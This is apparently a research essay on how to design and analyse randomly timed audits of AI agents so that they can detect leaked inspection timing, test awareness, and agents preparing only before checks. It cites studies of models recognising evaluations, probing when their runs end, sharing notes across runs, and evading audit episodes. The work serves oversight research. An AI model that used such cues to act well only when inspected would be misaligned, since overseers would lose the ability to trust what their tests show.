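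The results with a secret draw follow almost entirely from the rules of the simulation. The auditor tolerates an error of about 3 points, so it catches a 5-point exaggeration in any round it checks. A firm that has to guess the four audited rounds escapes detection only if it gets all four right, a 1 in 495 chance. The results hold only for these two strategies. The firms had nothing to gain or lose and did not learn, so the simulation is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do. Such an agent might exaggerate by 2 points and stay within the auditor's tolerance.

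The informed firm is still a useful example because the auditor sees four honest reports and has no reason for suspicion. Someone who could check all 12 rounds would find that the firm was honest only in the four audited ones. A firm guessing blindly which four rounds to be honest in would match the audits once in 495 attempts. Detecting a leak therefore requires records of what happens when there is no inspection, which an AI agent's log can provide.

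### Random audits of language models

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applied random audits to a language model's whole answers during training, so it does not test whether the model foresaw when an audit would occur. The model was trained on automatic scores, and audits added a more trustworthy score. Targeted audits picked answers on which two automatic graders disagreed by more than a threshold. A model that had learned to dodge these audits would produce many answers with disagreement just below the threshold. Random audits served as a placebo because they did not depend on the threshold and so gave the model no reason to stay below it.

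The model did not avoid the targeted audits on a large scale. These audits covered 8.2% of its answers instead of the planned 5%, and any avoidance was limited to answers close to the threshold. Random audits improved the model about as much per audit as targeted ones did.

*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that information about an audit draw can reach an agent before it acts, but does not establish that a real model would use such timing signals unprompted.

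Language models are poor at random selection. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) asked models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. When the requests had no identifiers, four models picked none in 384 answers. In 2,304 answers without an outside source of randomness, four models picked 78 requests, and every pick fitted a simple rule, such as a request number divisible by 100 or an identification code at the bottom of the possible range. The test included many such codes to make any rule visible, so these figures don't show how often models would pick requests in ordinary use. But a customer who knew the rule could avoid review by choosing a number that didn't fit it. An evaluator who asked a model to pick inspection steps might likewise get step 100, and another copy of that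 model could perhaps guess it.

### How behaviour changes over a run

Other studies confirm that agents work differently early and late in a job. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which had coding agents write tests from a specification, found that they mostly read and searched in the first few steps, and mostly wrote and ran code later. Gunsilius and colleagues analysed the steps coding agents took when reanalysing data from a well-known minimum wage study. The agents began writing their final reports around the middle of a run and spent a growing share of their steps on them towards the end. Written summaries, like checking, can therefore become more common late in a run anyway.

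Some of this drift leads to more drift. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls and found that a call was about 23 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path through the task if the previous call had done so. One early departure can therefore affect much of a run. The test statistic S allows for such clusters of departures, but someone comparing a few runs by eye could easily mistake a cluster for a reaction to an inspection.

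Larger changes can come near the end of the context window. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to compact their history, replacing part of it with a summary to free up room. The software warned each model when the window was almost full. With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 usually wrapped up and gave an answer after the warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their history. If an inspection always came shortly after this warning, Opus 5.5 would seem to rush its work before inspections, and the other three would seem to tidy their notes.

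The point at which behaviour changes can depend on a single line in the instructions. When Devoto and colleagues told the models to consider compacting only once the context window was 85% full, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 84% of a 128,000-token window, compared with 29% without that line. Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the line, and typically started at 16% without it. An evaluator can't assume that drift measured under one set of instructions will be the same under another.

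Cognition saw more gradual changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model ran many tool calls at once early in its context window and grew more cautious as the window filled. Because it consistently underestimated how much room it had left, these changes could begin well before the real limit.

Training can change such habits. Igbinedion and colleagues trained an open model on correct solutions that showed no worry about running out of room. The rate of such worry fell from 63% to 34% on seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which the model had not seen in training. They measured worry per puzzle, so the result doesn't show when it arises during a long job. But it is a good reason to measure drift again after each model update, at least for anyone who corrects for drift instead of comparing runs at the same step.

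### How well agents keep track of time

An agent can prepare for an event at a known time only if it can tell when that time is near. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agents' reach measured each run, but they could check a clock of their own. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39%, and Claude Fable 5.1 only 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable 1.9 times as long.

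Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. On open-ended tasks, where there was always more to do, it followed the requests much more closely, so its low score doesn't mean that it couldn't tell the time.

Astra's punctuality complicates inspections scheduled for the end of the requested period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 on-time runs in which Astra had used tools to do practical work. Near the end, Astra was still making progress in 11 runs, rechecked earlier work in 24, and went to sleep after apparently finishing in 14. An inspection at the end would therefore have come after rechecking in about half of these runs, although nothing about an inspection had prompted it.

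Like the negotiating agents described earlier, these agents relied heavily on outside cues to tell the time. For 23 finished tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long the work had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the session's records, and by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed timestamps and similar cues from them. Without those cues, Fable and Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6.

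An agent that cannot see a clock could still judge roughly how much time has passed from how much has happened, so hiding the clock would not make an event scheduled for a fixed time unpredictable. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that language models associate the amount of text in a conversation with the time it took. In a preliminary study for AgentTime, the number of visible events in a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a correlation of 0.91 with the session's running time.

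Agents tend to overestimate how long their own work will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated task durations by a factor of 4 to 7, and were off by a factor of 5 to 10 on tasks with several steps. The agents in AgentTime were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, usually too high. The tasks differed, so the smaller errors are only weak evidence of progress. An agent that overestimates how long its work will take might start preparing for a 5 p.m. inspection too early, unless it checks the clock.

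There is one report of agents trying to find out when something would happen to them, a public investigation by Von Arx and colleagues that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite. According to the investigation, agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs probed when their runs would end and used public wikis to share information between runs. If the attribution is correct, this is a good reason to take leaks through shared notes seriously. The investigation does not establish that the agents changed their work because of what they learned, which is what the test would measure.

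### Recognising a test

There is much more evidence that models notice tests, though the figures are hard to compare. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's own report on the model). In those results, the model identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The institute's figures given earlier, from Donnelly and colleagues, were much lower for the same two models, so the two accounts probably describe different measurements. In both accounts, the newer model recognized tests more often and spontaneously remarked on being tested less often.

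The scenario itself often reveals that an agent is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, to a judge model and asked which was real. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the test as real half the time. In five scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat, it did so only 4.6% of the time. Using real instructions, tools and code in the tests raised this to 32.8%.

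The same resources hardly helped in a scenario where the model received alerts that it would be shut down. The judge almost never mistook that test for real use. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations with harmful requests for tests. Routine bookkeeping should be easier to make convincing, because audits are a normal part of it.

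Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated between more and less realistic tests, so a recognisable test does not always change behaviour. If an agent is more careful throughout a run because it suspects a test, that would not look like a leak, but it could hide one, as could a high inspection rate.

### Shutdown tests

In the best-known shutdown tests, the model learns that a shutdown is coming. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the scenario that drew attention when Anthropic released Claude 4, in which the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Thorstad also describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger the shutdown. In Kissane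 and colleagues' scenario, the warning came from the alerts.

These announcements suit tests of whether a model resists a shutdown it knows about. But they make the tests unsuitable for detecting leaks, because a model that has read the warning has a legitimate reason to change its behaviour before the shutdown. In Schlatter's experiment, the model's behaviour also affects the timing, because it can delay the shutdown by not asking for another problem.

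*ShutdownMod* (2026) might be easier to adapt. It turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests by inserting a shutdown request, then measures how the agent responds. To test for foresight, an evaluator would need a live agent, a randomly chosen step for the request, and a measure of behaviour before that step.

Old recordings could still help check the analysis. Suppose an evaluator takes 200 finished bookkeeping runs and marks imaginary shutdowns in them at random, with a 2% chance at each step. The agent's actions were recorded before the draw, so the draw cannot have affected them. If the analysis regularly finds a shift in behavior before the imaginary shutdowns, it is wrong.

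### Memorised sequences in games

Programs exploited predictable tests long before language-model agents existed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that multiplied quickly, so they checked how fast the organisms copied themselves during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in all episodes except those.

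*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) discusses a related weakness in Atari games, which were once a standard test for learning programs. Each game started in the same state and had no outside source of randomness, so the same button presses always led to the same result. A program could score well by memorising a sequence of presses, without looking at the screen.

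Their remedy, called sticky actions, makes the game repeat the previous action with 25% probability at each step instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes buttons 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. If the player keeps pressing the new button, the delay before it works is memoryless, like the wait for an inspection under the 2% rule.

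Sticky actions have since become common. Gymnasium, a widely used software library for such experiments, applies the 25% rule by default in its current Atari games. Other experiments vary the game itself, using tools such as Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI released in 2019. Procgen generates new levels automatically, so researchers can train a program on some levels and test it on others. Both methods make memorised play fail, whereas a randomly timed inspection leaves the agent's work undisturbed until the inspection begins.

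## What a shift, or its absence, allows one to conclude

In the worked example, 38 of the bookkeeping agent's 200 random inspections came right after a recheck of the ledger, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Something is almost certainly wrong, but the cause may not be a leak. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* points out that negative controls are generally not specific to one kind of bias. Before looking for a leak, the evaluator should check whether chance or a fault in the test could explain the result.

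### Other explanations and how to check them

Repeating the test on new runs with the same analysis guards against false alarms caused by luck. At the 5% level, luck alone produces two false alarms in a row only once in 400 attempts. Repetition doesn't help if the test itself is faulty, because it will probably go wrong in the same way again.

To check the random number generator, the evaluator can run the program that makes the random draws a million times without an agent. Under the 2% rule it should order about 20,000 inspections, and luck would rarely move the total by more than 400. The draws can still follow a pattern when the total is right. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, one model asked to pick about 1% of requests at random chose 20 of 24 with low identification codes and none of 24 others. With ordinary codes, selecting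 requests by low code could still pick close to 1% of them, so the total would not reveal the pattern. The evaluator should therefore also check whether inspections are related to anything fixed before the run, such as the size of the ledger.

The evaluator can test whether the agent can influence the timing of inspections by replacing it with two scripts, one that rechecks the ledger at every step and one that never does. Both get the same ledger and the same random numbers. If inspections reach them at different steps, behaviour affects the timing. For example, if a step takes one minute without a recheck and three minutes with one, an inspection set for minute 60 reaches the first script at step 20 and the second at step 60.

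Discarded runs are harder to spot. Companies that show two versions of a website to random halves of their users watch for a similar problem, called a sample ratio mismatch. If 10,000 users split into 5,200 and 4,800, some users have probably gone missing from one group, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 16,000 tests. Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its tests and compares it to a fever because it can have many causes. Lukas Vermeer's *Taxonomy Of Causes* warns that detecting a mismatch is simple but finding its cause is often very hard.

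For the bookkeeping agent, counting inspections per step may not reveal the problem, because discarding a run removes its ordinary steps as well as its inspections. It is better to list every run that started and note where each failed run stopped. If crashes are unrelated to inspections, only about 2% should happen at an inspection step. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) made a similar check in *Propensity Inference*, a study of 23 language models in which about 6% of runs failed. Over 95% of the errors came from external infrastructure, and they clustered in time, so most failures probably happened before the model had written anything.

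Wrong timestamps have led to false results in much larger experiments. In 2011, the OPERA detector in Italy seemed to show tiny particles called neutrinos arriving from the CERN laboratory faster than light. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) traces this to a badly connected cable and a miscalibrated clock. A second detector about 160 metres away helped expose the cable fault, because some cosmic-ray particles crossed both detectors and the time between crossings should have stayed the same. According to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), this time changed in 2008, when OPERA's timing system was set up wrongly, and changed back when technicians reconnected the cable in December 2011.

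An evaluator can check the inspection log against the ledger's record of when the inspection software opened the file. If the log runs three steps late, ignoring the last three steps before each inspection would remove the false shift, but also a real one if the agent noticed preparations during those steps.

### Locating a leak

If the shift survives these checks, the evaluator can look for the leak by blocking the paths through which information might reach the agent. Pfungst did this with the horse Clever Hans. He hid the questioner, and he also ran most of his experiments both with questioners who knew the answer and with questioners who didn't, conditions that Skeptical Inquirer (2013) calls "with knowledge" and "without knowledge". Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner and when the questioner didn't know the answer, so the information came from the questioner and reached the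 horse by sight.

An AI agent may have several paths to the same information. If the inspection schedule is in both a shared folder and a backup, closing only one of them changes nothing. The evaluator should therefore close the paths one at a time and keep each one closed. In the following invented example, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it and covers 10,000 at-risk steps, 1,000 of which follow a recheck.

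| Change to the test | Inspections that followed a recheck (luck alone gives about 20) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38 |
| Clear the agent's notes between runs | 36 |
| Keep the inspection software loaded throughout | 39 |
| Stop telling staff the inspection times | 37 |
| Replace the stored schedule with a fresh draw after each step | 21 |

The shift disappears only in the last row. Since nothing else changed at that point, the agent probably got its information from the stored schedule or a copy of it. The result also makes late logging and discarded runs less likely explanations, because those faults would have affected the last row too. If the shift had persisted when a fresh draw was followed immediately by the inspection, the agent would have had no inspection time to find, and the evaluator should have suspected the logs or a generator whose internal state the agent could read.

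The evaluator should test the drop itself, because counts as close as 28 and 27 can put one row over the alarm threshold and leave another under it. Here, a gap as large as the one between the first four rows combined and the last would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

To find out which copy of the schedule the agent reads, the evaluator can keep the fresh draws and put a false schedule in one suspected place, with a randomly picked inspection step for each run. If the agent rechecks more often just before the false steps, it is reading that copy. This is better evidence than a shift that disappears, because the evaluator has brought the effect back on purpose.

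Sham events help when the suspected cue is something the agent can see, such as an inspector logging in. Suppose the agent rechecks after 30% of logins, compared with 10% of ordinary steps. If the rate is 30% whether or not an inspection follows, the agent is reacting to the login. If the rate is 45% when an inspection follows and 26% when the login is a sham, the agent is learning something that the login alone does not reveal.

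Drawing a new inspection time for each run also keeps a model from learning the time in training. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recalling a known benchmark among the ways models recognise a test. Recognising the test would not reveal a random inspection time, but if a published test always used the same seed, a model trained on its logs might remember that the inspection comes at step 63.

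A leak is much harder to locate when investigators can't control the paths it might take. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2017), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, studied American economic announcements, such as home sales figures. For nine of the 20 announcements that moved markets, stock or bond prices began to drift in the right direction about 30 minutes before the release. The drift tended to be stronger when organisations sent journalists the figures in advance and simply asked them to keep quiet. However, two of the four announcements that journalists did not receive early also showed a drift, so early press access can't be the whole explanation. The organisations also chose their own procedures and may differ in other ways. Kurov and colleagues leave the source open, whereas an evaluator who controls the paths can change one and run the test again.

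The evaluator can also look for leaks without measuring the agent's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues ran the same actions from the same starting state with and without an audit, and compared everything an agent would have seen. If a program can tell the two runs apart from this record, information about the audit is getting through. A program's failure to do so does not show that the audit is secret, because a better program might succeed.

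### Why the absence of a shift does not prove secrecy

A leaked cue produces a shift only if the agent notices it, acts on it, and acts in a way that the evaluator measures.

In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an agent received emailed instructions to skip a forbidden action if it saw an audit notice. Although the notice fully revealed the audit, the agent still took the action in 14.6% of cases with the notice, compared with 22.1% without it. When the cue was instead an extra tool that appeared only during audits, the rate did not fall, perhaps because the agent overlooked the tool.

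Agents can also notice a cue without changing their behaviour. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, hints that people would review a model's actions seldom had a large or consistent effect on misbehaviour. In Claude 4.5 models, however, the hints had about as large an effect as a conflict of goals on how often the models remarked on being tested.

Even when an agent does act, the evaluator may miss it by examining the wrong period. Some earlier studies of economic announcements examined only the last two or ten minutes before the release and found no movement. Kurov and colleagues argue that such short windows miss a gradual drift, though the drift was also weaker in earlier years, so the short windows may not be the only reason these studies found nothing. Similarly, an evaluator who checks only the five steps before an inspection will miss an agent that tidies its ledger ten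 steps before it.

Bots and colleagues add that a negative control can show no effect because there are too few data or because it does not share the main comparison's sources of bias. They recommend deciding beforehand what will count as a null result. For inspections, an upper limit on the size of the leak is more useful than a statement that the test found nothing. If exactly 20 of 200 inspections follow a recheck, the evaluator can be 95% confident that leaks prompt a recheck before fewer than about 5% of inspections. This limit does not cover leaks that the agent ignores.

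### Planting a cue

To measure how sensitive the test is, the evaluator can run a positive control, a separate set of runs in which the evaluator leaks the timing deliberately. For example, the ledger could slow down for three steps before every inspection. Suppose the agent then rechecks before 120 of 200 inspections. It would have rechecked before 10% of them anyway, so the slowdown prompts a recheck about 56% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.6). Dividing the 5% limit on leaks that prompt a recheck by 0.56 gives a limit of about 9% on all leaks of this kind.

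That figure applies only to cues like the planted one. An agent that reacts to a message reading "inspection at step 63" may miss a slow ledger, so the evaluator should plant cues of several kinds and strengths. The agent should not have access to notes from these runs during the real test, since it may learn from them what to look for.

If the planted cue has no effect, the evaluator can investigate why by telling the agent to recheck whenever the ledger slows down. If a shift now appears, the agent can notice the slowdown and the test can measure the response, so the agent had probably been ignoring the cue. If there is still no shift, either the agent can't detect the slowdown or the measurement is faulty.

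Ideally, the analysts don't know which data contain the cue. LIGO and its partner Virgo, which search for gravitational waves, once added a fake signal to their data without telling the analysts. The analysts knew this could happen, but they wrote and approved a paper announcing a discovery before learning that the signal was fake. The exercise tested the whole process, including people's judgement. AI researchers do something similar when they implant hidden behaviours in models to test auditing methods, as in *AuditBench* (2026). In that benchmark, an auditing agent succeeds only if its answer captures the core of the implanted behaviour.

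### How much a result should change one's mind

The meaning of a result also depends on how likely a leak was beforehand. Suppose 10% of tests have a leak, and the test detects 80% of leaks. Out of 1,000 tests:

| | Shift found | No shift found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tests with a leak | 80 | 20 |
| 900 tests without a leak, 5% false alarms | 45 | 855 |
| 900 tests without a leak, 1% false alarms | 9 | 891 |

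At the 5% false-alarm rate, 80 of the 125 shifts come from leaks, so a shift raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 64%. At the 1% rate, a shift raises the probability to 90% (80 of 89), but keeping the power at 80% takes about 60% more inspections. A second, independent positive result at the 5% rate would raise the probability from 64% to about 97%.

If the test finds no shift at a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of a leak falls from 10% to about 2% (20 of 875). That drop depends heavily on the test's 80% power. If planted cues show that the test would detect only 20% of leaks, finding no shift lowers the probability to 8.6%.

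These calculations assume that luck is the only source of false alarms. Suppose that 6% of leak-free tests have a fault that always produces a shift. The 6% is Microsoft's rate of mismatches and is only an illustration, since many mismatches would come from faults that don't produce a shift. With such faults, a shift would mean a leak 45% of the time at the 5% false-alarm rate and 56% at the 1% rate. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because it does not reduce the false alarms that faults cause. An evaluator who already has a clear result should therefore check logs and crashes before collecting more data.

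### Random and forecastable events together

Random inspections are most informative alongside inspections that the agent could legitimately foresee, such as ones at the end of each month. The evaluator needs a fair comparison for the foreseeable inspections too, because accountants recheck their figures when they close the month's books anyway. For example, the evaluator can choose companies at random to receive month-end inspections, let the agent learn which ones do, and compare its month-end rechecking between the two groups.

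| Shift before month-end inspections | Shift before random inspections | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The agent may be forecasting, or month-end inspections may have cues of their own |
| Yes | Yes | There is a leak or a fault, which may also explain the month-end shift |
| No | Yes | There is a leak or a fault, and no sign of forecasting |
| No | No | There is no sign of either, which means little unless a planted cue produced a shift |

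When both shifts appear, subtracting one from the other isolates forecasting only if the leak has the same effect in both cases. But the effect may differ, because an agent that already expects a month-end inspection may respond more to a slow ledger, or it may have finished its rechecking and not respond at all.

The result in the first row could come from forecasting, where the agent works out from past inspections when the next one is due. It could also come from a cue left by staff, who know the month-end date too and may clear out a shared folder the day before. Staff cannot prepare this way for random inspections, so the random version cannot reveal that cue. According to *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, a negative control should match the main comparison in timing as well. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative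 controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the main comparison's biases.

The evaluator can get better evidence by removing the cues while keeping the agent's expectation of an inspection. For example, the instructions could announce month-end inspections for some randomly chosen companies, while nobody prepares for them. If the agent rechecks more at closing time in those companies, it can't be reacting to a tidied folder or a slow ledger. As a further check, the evaluator could move the announced date to the tenth of the month. An agent that forecasts should change its habits before the first inspection on the new date, while one that has only learned to associate closing time with inspections should keep rechecking at the end of the month.

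### Whether reading the preparations counts as forecasting

Someone might object that this approach treats a legitimate forecast as contamination. An agent that sees an inspector log in and concludes that an inspection is coming has predicted it from evidence and some knowledge of how inspections work, just as a sailor predicts a storm from dark clouds.

Financial researchers face the same question. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes a way to predict economic announcements from information that was common knowledge beforehand, and argues that well-informed trading before an announcement need not come from a leak. Kurov and colleagues found that prices gathered daily from websites helped to predict surprises in the official inflation figures, and few people would consider it cheating for a trader to collect those prices.

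The objection is right that an agent that infers an upcoming inspection from the login is predicting it, even though the login is a leak. Finding a leak therefore does not show that the agent reacted to a signal without understanding it.

Whether the login spoils the test depends on which ability the evaluator wants to measure. If it is the ability to forecast inspections from the task itself (the calendar, the state of the books and the record of past inspections), then the login contaminates the test, because it lets an agent without that ability appear to have it.

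A company that wants to know whether real inspections will catch its agent off guard should instead keep the cues that come with them. If real inspectors log in a few minutes early, the test should include the login, because removing it would make the inspections look more surprising than they are. If the agent's behavior then shifts before the inspections, they are not catching it off guard, whether the shift comes from reasoning, habit or both.

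The evaluator may also want to study the ability to read preparations. In that case, the evaluator can change what a login means, for example by stating in the instructions that inspectors will log in only to update software for the next ten runs. An agent that understands why logins matter should then stop rechecking after them, while one that has only learned to recheck after a login will probably continue.
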